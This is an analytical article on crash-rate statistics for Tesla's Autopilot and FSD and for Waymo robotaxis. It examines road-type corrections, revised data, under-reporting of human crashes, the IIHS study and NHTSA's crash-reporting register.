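Teslas using FSD travel eight times as far between major collisions as the average US vehicle, but only 2.4 times as far as manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The smaller number is the better guide for a Tesla owner deciding whether to turn on FSD.

### Autopilot's advantage after a correction for road type

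Drivers used Autopilot mostly on fast roads, which have fewer crashes per mile. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated how much this affected Tesla's comparison. In Tesla's reports for the 11 quarters from July 2018 to March 2021, crashes per 100 million miles averaged 27.6 with Autopilot and 48.7 with active safety features only, so Autopilot's rate was 43 percent lower.

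Tesla did not break down its data by road type, so Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, used two other studies to do so. MIT researchers had recorded driving in 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. In those recordings, 93 percent of Autopilot miles but only 30 percent of other miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more. In a national study of about 3,500 drivers, non-freeway roads had 2.01 times as many crashes per mile as freeways.

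The correction takes three lines of arithmetic. Set the crash rate on freeways to 1 and the rate on other roads to 2.01. If Autopilot had no effect on safety, the two mixes of roads would give these average rates:

Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07

Active safety only: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

The difference in roads alone would make the crash rate without Autopilot 1.71 / 1.07 = 1.60 times the rate with it. In Tesla's figures, it was 1.77 times as high. Dividing 1.77 by 1.60 gives 1.11, so Autopilot's crash rate was about 10 percent lower on comparable roads, which matches Goodall's result.

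Autopilot therefore keeps its lead in a quarter only if cars using it went more than 1.59 times as far between crashes as cars without it. In its weakest quarter, the last of 2019, they went only 1.46 times as far, so Autopilot's adjusted crash rate is about 9 percent higher. Goodall reports the same reversal, with 52.6 crashes per 100 million miles for Autopilot and 48.3 without it. The second quarter of 2019 also reverses (49.4 with Autopilot, 46.3 without), and the third is almost a tie. In its best quarter, early 2020, Autopilot still leads by 32 percent. Without the number of crashes, nobody outside Tesla can tell how much of this variation is due to chance.

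The 10 percent is also less solid than it looks, because it depends on the 2.01. Goodall calculated that ratio from crashes serious enough to report to the police, as the closest match to Tesla's definition. The national study has rates for other kinds of crashes, and putting them through the same formula gives very different answers:

| Crashes used to compare roads | Rate on other roads relative to freeways | Autopilot's crash rate after correction |
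|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployed | 0.90 | 47% lower |
| Severe | 1.83 | 15% lower |
| Severe or police-reportable (Goodall's choice) | 2.01 | 10% lower |
| All, including minor | 3.38 | 30% higher |

The first row seems closest to what Tesla counts, but it is based on only about nine crashes. Autopilot's advantage disappears when the ratio exceeds 2.3.

Tesla has since published better evidence in *Article 39*, a dashboard for European regulators that gives major collisions by road type. In 2025, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 3.5 times as many major collisions per mile off the highway as on it, and did 46 percent of their miles on highways. If those two numbers replace Goodall's, and the share of Autopilot miles driven on highways stays at 93 percent, Autopilot comes out 14 percent worse, so road type alone could reverse the old comparison. This doesn't prove that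 Autopilot was worse, because Tesla's highway category is narrower than "55 mph or more," and Autopilot would still come out ahead if it did less than about 86 percent of its miles on such highways.

Goodall makes other assumptions that outsiders cannot check. Much of the MIT driving was around Boston, and drivers elsewhere may have used Autopilot differently. The correction also treats all freeway miles as equally risky, although drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare to exit, when crashes are more likely. This would make Autopilot look safer than it is. Goodall also found that correcting for the age of Tesla owners raises their crash rates by about 11 percent, which matters for comparisons with the general public but barely affects comparisons between two groups of Tesla drivers.

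### The figures Tesla revised afterwards

In January 2023 Tesla replaced its published crash figures going back to 2018, saying it had found crashes in which no restraint had deployed, crashes counted twice, and invalid or duplicate mileage records. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compared the new figures with archived copies of the old ones. Autopilot's crash rates changed by between −11 and +13 percent and fell by 3.6 percent on average, a plausible result of correcting such errors.

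The figures for driving without Autopilot changed much more. Tesla had merged the groups with and without active safety features, so the revised rate should have been an average of the two old ones, weighted by miles. Most drivers leave these features on. In one study of cars brought in for service, 93 percent of front crash prevention systems were switched on. The revised rate should therefore have been close to the lower rate, for cars with the features, but it was close to the higher one. In the first quarter of 2021, the old rates were 48.8 with the features and 102.2 without, and the revised rate was 101.6. In seven of the 11 quarters, the revised rate was higher than both old rates, which is impossible unless the underlying records also changed.

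Goodall considered several explanations. Tesla might have counted a car as having active safety features only when all of them were running, but they never all run at once, because one works only below 10 mph and others only above 40 mph. Tesla might have used some other threshold, or data might be missing. Tesla's later reports define the group without active safety features as early cars that never had them. Those cars drove 0.6 percent of manual miles in 2025, so they seem unlikely to have dominated the average a few years earlier.

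In the revised data, Autopilot's crash rate over the same 11 quarters is 62 percent lower than the rate without it, compared with 43 percent lower in the original data. Applying Goodall's road correction to the revised figures leaves a 40 percent advantage instead of 10 percent, and the correction does not reverse the comparison in any quarter. This assumes that the merged group also drove 30 percent of its miles on fast roads. Anyone who downloaded the data after January 2023 would have reached a much more favorable conclusion about the same driving.

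### Ten times safer than the average driver

In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, said that a car on FSD was ten times safer. Reuters examined the claim in May 2026 and had 11 traffic safety researchers review Tesla's method. Ten of them called the statistics misleading marketing.

The biggest problem was that Tesla counted different crashes on each side of the comparison. For its own cars, it counted crashes in which a restraint such as an airbag deployed. For the rest of the country, it used federal data on crashes in which a truck towed at least one vehicle away, and many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters with airbag crashes on both sides. The distance between crashes for Tesla's cars fell from ten times the national figure to about three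 times. Two other researchers checked his work.

Tesla explains on its methodology page why it chose the tow-away database. One federal database covers only fatal crashes, and another covers all crashes reported to the police, about 72 percent of which involve only property damage. The tow-away database falls in between, and Tesla considers it the closest match to its own major collisions. Tesla also points out that many crashes go unreported to the police, which makes the national average look safer than it is. These are sensible reasons for choosing the database, but they don't explain why Tesla used every vehicle in it, since the database records whether airbags deployed.

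If the factor of three also applies to the February 2026 figures, FSD's eightfold advantage over the average vehicle falls to about 2.7-fold. The average vehicle would then go about 2 million miles between airbag crashes, nearly as far as a manually driven Tesla with modern safety features. That is a little surprising for a much older fleet, and the correction may be too large because Tesla's definition includes other one-use restraints, such as seat belt tensioners, that can fire without an airbag.

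Vehicle age is another problem with the comparison. Teslas are 4.1 years old on average and US vehicles 12.8, and most manufacturers added automatic braking and blind-spot monitoring in the years between. Nobody has calculated an exact correction for age, but Tesla's own fleet gives a rough idea of its size. Tesla's cars with active safety features go 2.6 times as far between major collisions as its early cars without them. A difference that large would cancel nearly all of the 2.7-fold advantage that remains after correcting for the mismatch in crash types, so the two corrections together could eliminate it.

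The separate figures for highways and for minor collisions are even weaker comparisons with the public. The federal sources have no road breakdown that matches Tesla's, so Tesla split the national rate in the same proportions as its manually driven fleet. It estimated the national rate of minor collisions from the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own cars, so its claim that FSD has "7x fewer" minor collisions uses a baseline derived from Tesla drivers.

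Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters. NHTSA referred questions about the claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment and has brought no enforcement action against the company.

### FSD against manually driven Teslas

Tesla rightly calls the comparison within its own fleet the most valid one, because the cars report crashes in the same way whether or not FSD is on, and most of the age gap disappears. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineering professor and a critic of the company's statistics, also prefers this comparison. In *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025), he noted that it reduced FSD's advantage on highways to 1.8 times, with 8.9 million miles between major collisions with FSD on and 5 million with it off.

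Tesla gave European regulators the counts needed to standardise this comparison. They cover North America from January to October 2025:

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD collisions per million miles | Manual collisions per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | −45% |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | −69% |
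| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | −50% |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | −40% |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 | −61% |

Weighting FSD's rates by the manual drivers' mix of roads gives 0.26 collisions per million miles, which is 48 percent below the manual rate. This correction removes about a fifth of FSD's advantage. It can't reverse the result, because FSD has a lower rate than manual driving on every type of road. Drivers also use FSD on a wider range of roads than they used Autopilot, so differences in road mix distort the comparison less.

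The five-second rule could count some of FSD's crashes as manual. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, and otherwise to manual driving. Tesla chose this window because drivers need time to notice a hazard and take over, and because the system sometimes disengages just before a crash. But federal rules require companies to report crashes up to 30 seconds after such a system disengages, and a driver who takes over in a bad situation may need longer than five seconds to get out of it. Counting such a crash as manual lowers FSD's crash rate and raises the manual one. A longer window would catch more of these crashes, but it would also include some that had nothing to do with FSD.

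Tesla has not published how many collisions fall between five and 30 seconds, but its other counts can be used to estimate how many would erase FSD's advantage. FSD had 382 major collisions in the 2025 data. At manual rates, the same miles on the same roads would have produced about 750. About 350 collisions would have to be reclassified from manual to FSD to make the two equal, nearly doubling FSD's total. Because of the five-second rule, the true difference is probably smaller than the reported one, but the rule alone is unlikely to have reversed it.

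Koopman also pointed out that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them. These missing reports make any Tesla look safer against the national average. They matter less when comparing Teslas driven with FSD on and off, as long as the same share of crashes goes unreported in both cases.

The most serious remaining problem is a selection effect, because drivers decide when to use FSD. They may switch it off in heavy rain or confusing traffic, and the owners who pay for it may drive more carefully than those who don't. Tesla acknowledges that it does not control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. It told regulators to read the results as "observational associations," and "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment," but it leaves out this caution when it promises buyers that FSD "keeps you safer." To cancel the advantage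 that remains after standardisation, differences in conditions and drivers would have to make manual miles about 1.9 times as dangerous as FSD miles on the same type of road. That is a large gap, but road type alone produced a factor of 1.59 for Autopilot, and several influences could add up here. Koopman concluded that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous.

### Can more city driving make the total worse?

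FSD's record could also appear to worsen if drivers use assistance more in cities, because that can raise the overall crash rate even when the system is no worse on any type of road. *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* (Nedelea, October 2025) reported that crashes in Tesla's old series had risen for a third straight quarter.

In Tesla's counts, the share of FSD miles driven off the highway grew from 32 percent in the first ten months of 2024 to 37 percent in the same months of 2025. If the crash rate on each type of road had stayed at its 2024 level, this shift would have raised the overall rate by 12 percent, from 0.25 to 0.28 major collisions per million miles. Instead, the overall rate fell by 20 percent, because the rates on all three types of non-highway road dropped by about 40 percent. It would have fallen by 26 percent if the mix of roads had stayed the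 same as in 2024, so the growth in non-highway driving hid part of the improvement.

The shift seems to have continued. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that the non-highway share rose from 36 percent in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42 percent in its October 2026 report. At 2025 crash rates, that change would shorten the average distance between major collisions from about 5.1 to 4.7 million miles, raising the crash rate by 7 percent. A much larger increase would need another explanation. The mix alone also could not make FSD's crash rate higher than that of manual driving. Even if drivers used FSD only off the highway, in the same proportions as now, its rate would be 0.34, below the manual total of 0.51.

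### What European regulators did with the figures

Tesla needed exemptions from international rules on driver assistance to sell FSD in Europe. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company showed regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands a slide claiming that cars on FSD go more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver. Stan's account summarizes records that Reuters obtained.

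Tesla froze its collision data in October 2025, then spent several months auditing them with the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. Tesla reports that they checked whether each collision was labeled with the right type of driving, removed duplicates and compared the records with data from the cars. An audit like this can catch the kind of error that led to the 2023 revision, but it can't show whether drivers switched FSD off in bad weather.

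By late July 2026 the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had approved the system. These approvals don't show that regulators endorsed the sevenfold claim, because Tesla also submitted other evidence, including 793,000 miles of FSD driving by its own engineers in eight European countries.

The dashboard also compares FSD in North America with manually driven Teslas in Europe, which crash less often than those in North America. On highways the two rates are the same, at about 0.12 major collisions per million miles. FSD's rate is 4 percent lower on local roads, 16 percent lower on urban collectors and 43 percent lower on arterials. Weighted by the European mix of roads, FSD's overall advantage is about 14 percent, compared with 48 percent against North American drivers. Roads and traffic differ between the continents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of FSD, but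 European regulators could not assume that the North American advantage would hold in Europe.

According to zecar, Tesla also reported that its European customers had 5.2 times fewer collisions with FSD than with manual driving in the five countries. EVANNEX, which sells Tesla accessories, reports no highway collisions in 41.9 million kilometers with FSD and 88 in 429.3 million with manual driving. At the manual rate, FSD would have had between eight and nine collisions, so chance is a poor explanation for zero. Still, zero collisions over that distance is compatible with a true rate as high as 43 percent of the manual one, and drivers again chose when to switch the system on.

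## Robotaxis against human drivers whose crashes go unreported

When driverless cars are compared with human drivers, most of the missing crash records are for the human drivers, which makes the driverless cars look worse. Missing mileage had the opposite effect in the Autosteer case. Until June 2025, US operators of driverless cars had to report any contact that caused damage, however slight, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. Two early studies of Google's test cars reached opposite conclusions because they treated this gap differently. The gap still affects comparisons for Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project.

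### Two studies of Google's test cars

In *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles*, Schoettle and Sivak (2015) counted 11 crashes in 1.2 million miles of automated driving. Google's cars drove 99 percent of those miles and had all of the crashes. The self-driving cars had 9.1 crashes per million miles, compared with a national rate of 1.9 based on police reports, so they seemed to crash almost five times as often.

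The paper then adjusted the human rate for unreported crashes. If a share *u* of crashes goes unreported, the true number is the reported number divided by 1 − *u*. Federal estimates put *u* at 60 percent for crashes with only property damage and 24 percent for those with injuries, so the paper multiplied the first group by 2.5 and the second by 1.32. This raised the human rate to 4.1, still less than half the self-driving rate. Because the 95 percent confidence intervals just overlapped (4.5 to 16.3 for the self-driving cars, 3.5 to 4.7 for people), the paper said that the self-driving cars might have the lower rate. This was generous to the cars, because if they were as safe as a human driver with a rate of 4.1, they would have had 11 or more crashes over this distance only about 1.4 percent of the time.

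Google commissioned the second study from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI). In January 2016 Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, in *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data*, compared Google's cars with continuously filmed drivers, from the same national study that Goodall later used to correct Tesla's figures. Cameras and sensors recorded these drivers' crashes whether or not anyone called the police. Analysts graded both fleets' crashes on one scale:

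| Severity | Filmed drivers, 34.0 million miles | Of these, known to be reported to police | Google cars, 1.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: airbag, injury, tow or hard impact | 120 | 34 | 2 |
| Level 2: roughly $1,500 of damage or more | 179 | 12 | 2 |
| Level 3: minor contact | 633 | 0 | 7 |

Seven of the Google cars' 11 crashes were of a kind that none of the filmed drivers was known to have reported. According to VTTI (2016), the initial rates were 8.7 crashes per million miles for Google and 1.9 for the nation. The result reversed when the researchers dropped those seven crashes to match severity and corrected for unreported crashes, which brought the rates to 3.2 for Google and 4.2 for the nation.

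The reversal was uncertain because only four Google crashes remained. The confidence interval for their rate runs from about 0.9 to 8.1 crashes per million miles, which includes the human rate. VTTI said there was too much uncertainty to conclude with confidence that the cars had fewer serious crashes.

Both studies also contained an error that made self-driving cars look more dangerous. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* that both studies compared the number of self-driving cars that crashed with the number of human crashes. When two human drivers hit each other, two vehicles have crashed, but the national total goes up by one. Police-reported crashes in 2022 involved 1.78 vehicles on average. The table below adjusts the 2013 national rate using that ratio and the three estimates of under-reporting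 in Blanco and colleagues' slides, *Safety on City Streets*.

| Assumed share of human crashes unreported | Human crashes per million miles | Human-driven vehicles in crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Low (15% of injury crashes, 35% of damage-only) | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Moderate (25%, 60%) | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| High (72%, 93%) | 22 | 38 |

Google's rate of 3.2 is above the first two figures in the middle column and below the other two, so the published reversal depends on applying at least the moderate correction. In the last column, which has the right units, Google's cars have a lower crash rate than human drivers in every row, although the difference in the first row is negligible. The same unit correction raises the human rate in the 2015 study from 4.1 to about 7.3, close enough to the self-driving rate of 9.1 that chance could explain the difference.

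The filmed drivers' crash rate doesn't depend on police reports, so it can be used to check the correction. After weighting for age, Goodall estimates that they had 6.7 level 1 and 2 crashes per million miles, close to the 7.4 in the moderate row. Including minor crashes, they had 26 per million miles, three times Google's rate. But about 60 percent of their minor crashes were road departures. Excluding those, they had roughly 8 minor crashes per million miles, and Google's cars had between 5 and 6.

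### Building a human baseline

Waymo's current baselines descend from the method in Scanlon and colleagues' paper, all of whose authors worked for Waymo. It starts from public police and mileage records, so outsiders can repeat it. These are the national figures for 2022:

| Step | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|
| Divide police-reported crashes by all miles driven | 1.9 |
| Count crashed vehicles instead of crashes | 3.3 |
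| Keep only passenger vehicles | 3.4 |
| Leave out freeways | 4.1 |
| Add unreported crashes, using federal estimates | 8.9 |
| Or add them using an estimate from the filmed drivers | 19.8 |

Every step raises the human crash rate and so favors the robotaxi, which is a reason to check each one closely. The first three steps are hard to dispute. Waymo operates passenger cars, and until recently it kept them off freeways, where human drivers crash about a third as often per mile. The last step is much less certain. The federal estimate relies partly on a telephone survey that set no minimum for damage, and the filmed-driver estimate relies on people's own accounts of whether police filed a report. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*, concede that baselines for minor crashes need clearer lower thresholds.

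The human crash rate also has to come from the same city, because rates differ between cities. Before any correction, Scanlon and colleagues found 5.9 crashed vehicles per million miles on San Francisco's surface streets, 4.3 in the county that contains Phoenix and 3.4 in Los Angeles County. The California figures are probably too low, because some police agencies there don't send all of their damage-only reports to the state. Injury crashes make up 68 percent of San Francisco's total, compared with 29 percent nationally, which suggests that many minor crashes are missing. Waymo now also weights each part of a city by how much its cars drive there.

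Comparing crashes of similar severity reduces the reporting problem. A crash that sets off an airbag or badly hurts someone usually brings an ambulance, a tow truck or an insurance claim, so it is harder to hide from the police. Federal estimates put the unreported share at 27 percent for people with moderate injuries and 6 percent for those with serious ones. But when San Francisco's health department compared hospital and police records, it found no police report for 39 percent of severely injured vehicle occupants.

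Tow-aways are a misleading measure of crash severity because robotaxi operators often tow a barely damaged car when a sensor has failed or the car can't resume driving by itself. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. If any tow marks a crash as serious, same-direction sideswipes make up 2.2 times as large a share of driverless cars' serious crashes as of human drivers'. The ratio falls to 0.34 if only a tow of the other vehicle counts.

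### Waymo's latest figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided for each outcome, and the counts below are calculated from those figures. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals based on the counts, with the human rate treated as known.

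| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

Only the injury baseline includes a correction for under-reporting. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes are never reported to police, so it divides the reported rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to that rate falls from 82 to 74 percent. In Los Angeles, where Waymo's advantage is smallest, the reduction falls from 65 to 49 percent. The dispute over the correction therefore affects the size of the advantage but can't reverse it. Unreported crashes can only add to the human total, so the uncorrected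 rate is the lowest that these records allow.

The serious-injury row is also missing data on Waymo's side. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports, and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If ten such cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would drop to 78 percent, and if 55 did, it would disappear.

### An independent count

An obvious objection is that Waymo employees designed the method and calculated the results. Waymo replies that journals have peer-reviewed the method, that its crash data come from reports to a federal register, and that anyone can download them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, provided a stronger answer in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses a separate human baseline built from state records. Rather than correcting for unreported human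 crashes, it removes the robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported.

The researchers reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents. They then excluded those that were not on public roads, were not really crashes or happened under manual control, which left 736. They read the description of each remaining incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had neither expensive sensors nor a famous name.

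Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million, which is 83 percent above the police-reported human rate of 4.06. The researchers judged only 64 of those incidents to be reportable or possibly reportable. Counting only those 64 gives a rate of 1.28 per million, which is 68 percent below the human rate (interval 60 to 75 percent).

The result depends on which incidents are judged reportable, but Waymo would match the human rate only if 203 of the 372 incidents were reportable. Teoh and colleagues call their method conservative, partly because police were involved in only 68 percent of the crashes they judged clearly reportable. It is doubtful that the method is conservative, since police were also involved in 16 percent of the much larger group they rejected. Across all companies, that is about 180 rejected crashes, more than the 159 they kept. If 16 percent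 of Waymo's rejected incidents were counted too, its rate would be about 2.3, still 44 percent below the human rate.

Another weakness is that the operators write the descriptions. Jang used a language model to apply a similar test to a larger set of reports. The model labelled 18 percent of crashes with a deployed airbag as not reportable, because the text never mentioned the airbag. The IIHS team avoided that mistake by also checking the register's airbag field.

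Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human baseline in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure is based on two Waymo crashes. Waymo's smaller advantage in San Francisco may partly reflect missing reports of damage-only crashes in California, and the human baseline there also covers Oakland and the suburbs.

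IIHS is not fully independent of Waymo. Teoh and Kidd helped write a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff, and they had to use the company's mileage because no other source exists. If Waymo overstated its miles, both analyses would be wrong in the same direction. However, overstated mileage alone could produce the IIHS result only if Waymo had reported about three times the true figure.

### Does the direction survive?

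| Waymo crashes counted | Waymo rate | Human baseline | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reported incidents | 7.4 | Police-reported, IIHS | 4.06 | +83% |
| All reported incidents | 7.4 | National, federal correction | 8.9 | −17% |
| All reported incidents | 7.4 | National, filmed-driver correction | 19.8 | −62% |
| Judged reportable | 1.28 | Police-reported, IIHS | 4.06 | −68% |
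| Any injury | 0.67 | National, no correction | 1.21 | −44% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | IIHS, four cities, no correction | 1.42 | −53% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | Waymo's baseline, no correction | 2.56 | −74% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | Waymo's baseline, corrected | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo does worse than human drivers only in the first row, which compares all of its crashes, however minor, with only the human crashes reported to police. For crashes of all kinds, the size of Waymo's advantage depends almost entirely on which correction for unreported human crashes one accepts. For injuries, Waymo does better with every baseline. The IIHS row weights that study's human crash rates by Waymo's recent mileage in each city, so the rates and the mileage come from somewhat different years.

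Geography affects the human crash rate more than under-reporting does. Waymo's rate for human drivers in San Francisco, which concentrates on the streets where Waymo drives, is about 4.6 injury crashes per million miles before the correction for under-reporting. The IIHS rate is 1.27 because it covers the whole urban area. Waymo's approach is more relevant to its own service, but a reader who distrusts it can use the IIHS rate and still find that Waymo has 47 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

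Insurance claims can include crashes missing from police records, because a driver who avoids calling the police can't stop the other party from making a claim. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered more than 25 million miles and found that the robotaxis had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Against cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Waymo staff again co-wrote the study.

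### What the averages leave out

All of these baselines include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo defends including them because it wants to measure the effect on roads as they are now. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful driver needs a stricter test. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Goodall, which estimated that sober, rested and attentive drivers crash at two thirds of the average rate. Waymo's rate is 53 percent below the IIHS baseline after that baseline is lowered by a third.

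Empty cars also lower the injury figures, since nobody inside can be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes involved an empty Waymo. Among crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, Jang found that someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless ones and 66 percent of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28 percent to 44, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good argument that its cars do reduce injuries, although the reduction for a passenger may be smaller than 82 percent.

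Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to judge whether they are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the national rate for surface streets, human-driven cars covering Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be involved in about five fatal crashes. Scanlon and colleagues calculated that a fleet with half the human rate of fatal crashes would need about 1.45 billion miles for a good chance of proving it, and one with a tenth of the rate would need 340 million. For this reason, Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries instead of reporting them separately. It also cites its own simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Simulations are weaker evidence than miles on the road. Scanlon and colleagues also warn that performance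 in minor crashes may not predict performance in severe ones, which involve a different mix of crash types.

Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, and the company says it will report freeways separately once it has driven enough miles on them. Mixing the two road types would make the cars look safer than they are, as it did with Autopilot. If a fleet as safe as human drivers moved a fifth of its driving to freeways but was still compared with the surface-street baseline, it would seem to crash 13 percent less often than they do. The freeway baseline has to be local too, since human injury crashes per freeway mile are almost 3.5 times as common in Atlanta as in Phoenix.

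## Crash registers and AI incident databases

The federal register that supplied the robotaxi crashes for the IIHS study lists incidents but no mileage. Waymo publishes its miles, but most companies in the register do not, so people tend to compare the counts themselves. But a count is the product of three things:

reported incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents reported

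Only the middle term measures safety, so a count can reliably rank two systems only if the other two terms are about the same for both or are known well enough to correct for.

### The first driver-assistance figures

In June 2021 NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes if automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. (Tesla's own statistics use a five-second window.) The order covers Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. It also covers automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, which do all of the driving under at least some conditions.

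The first data came out in NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), which covered 392 crashes of cars with Level 2 systems, from 12 companies. Tesla accounted for 273 of them (70 percent), Honda for 90 and Subaru for 10, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of automated vehicle crashes reported last year, many involving Teslas*. No other company had more than five.

Comparing Tesla's and Honda's crash rates requires the miles driven with driver-assistance systems on, which NHTSA did not ask for. Dividing by fleet size instead makes Tesla look far worse. Tesla had about 830,000 cars with these systems on the road, and Honda said it had about six million. Tesla therefore had 33 reported crashes per 100,000 cars and Honda had 1.5, so Tesla's figure goes from three times Honda's to 22 times. But Honda said it had bundled the systems into packages to sell more of them, so many of its owners may rarely have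 used them.

The share of crashes reported also differed. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically through telematics. Honda relied on customers, so it could miss a crash unless someone reported it and mentioned that the system was on. If Tesla's owners used their systems for five times as many miles per car, and Honda learned of only a quarter as large a share of its crashes as Tesla did, the two differences together would produce a factor of 20, which is nearly the whole gap. These numbers are invented, but the register has no data that would rule them out. Honda also noted a possible error in the other direction, because nobody had verified its customers' accounts and some of the reported crashes might not qualify.

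NHTSA said in its press release that it had not adjusted the data for fleet size or mileage, and that the data "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another."

The injury figures had a similar gap. Companies knew how badly people were hurt in only 98 of the 392 crashes, and 11 of those 98 involved a death or serious injury. That is 11 percent of the crashes with a known outcome, but the share for all 392 could be anywhere from 3 to 78 percent, depending on the unknown outcomes. The missing cases probably differ from the rest, because telematics can show that an airbag deployed without showing whether anyone was injured. NHTSA's tally also omits one fatal crash because the company left the automation type blank.

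### Companies that don't hear about their crashes

Tesla's share has since grown. The National Transportation Safety Board examined the register after two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) found that Tesla had filed 2,439 Level 2 reports by December 2025, about 85 percent of the total. Of the 19 other manufacturers, two had filed 99 and 60, and the rest had filed 31 or fewer each.

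Telematics produced 83 percent of Tesla's reports, and Tesla filed 95 percent of all telematics reports. Removing those reports for every company leaves Tesla with about 415 and the others with about 325, which lowers Tesla's share from 85 to about 56 percent. This overcorrects, since customers would eventually have told Tesla about some of the crashes its cars reported first. Still, much of Tesla's lead comes from how it learns of crashes.

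Ford's case shows how easily a manufacturer can miss crashes. Its cars send data to the company, but the data don't show whether an airbag deployed. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* notes that Ford learned of the fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post. It learned of the one in Philadelphia a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company. These are two of only three fatal Level 2 crashes that Ford has reported.

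Level 2 technology is also common in other brands. Among 2023 models from nine large manufacturers other than Tesla, 54 percent had the lane-centering feature that a Level 2 system needs. The NTSB accepted that some systems may perform better than others, but considered the gap between Tesla and the rest too large for that to be the only explanation. It concluded that the register probably misses many crashes. Tesla's systems could also have a higher crash rate, but the register's data can't show how much of the gap is due to that and how much to missing crashes.

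NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a crash once it has "notice" of it, but not to look for crashes. The order defines notice broadly enough to include news stories, lawsuits and unproven allegations. Consumer Reports objected that a manufacturer can still avoid reporting by not collecting crash data, and proposed that any company technically able to detect crashes should have to do so. The NTSB would go further and require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer of a crash automatically.

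The NTSB had also asked for the missing denominator, the number of miles driven with automation on. After the 2016 Williston crash, which led to NHTSA's Autosteer calculation, it recommended that manufacturers report this figure. NHTSA never required them to, and in 2026 the NTSB closed the recommendation as "Unacceptable Action."

### How a new threshold can look like a trend

NHTSA changed the order in June 2025. These are the main differences:

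| | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 crashes that count | Death, trip to hospital, airbag, tow-away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user involved | The same, without tow-aways |
| Minor crashes of automated driving systems | Any property damage | Damage over $1,000, or less if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
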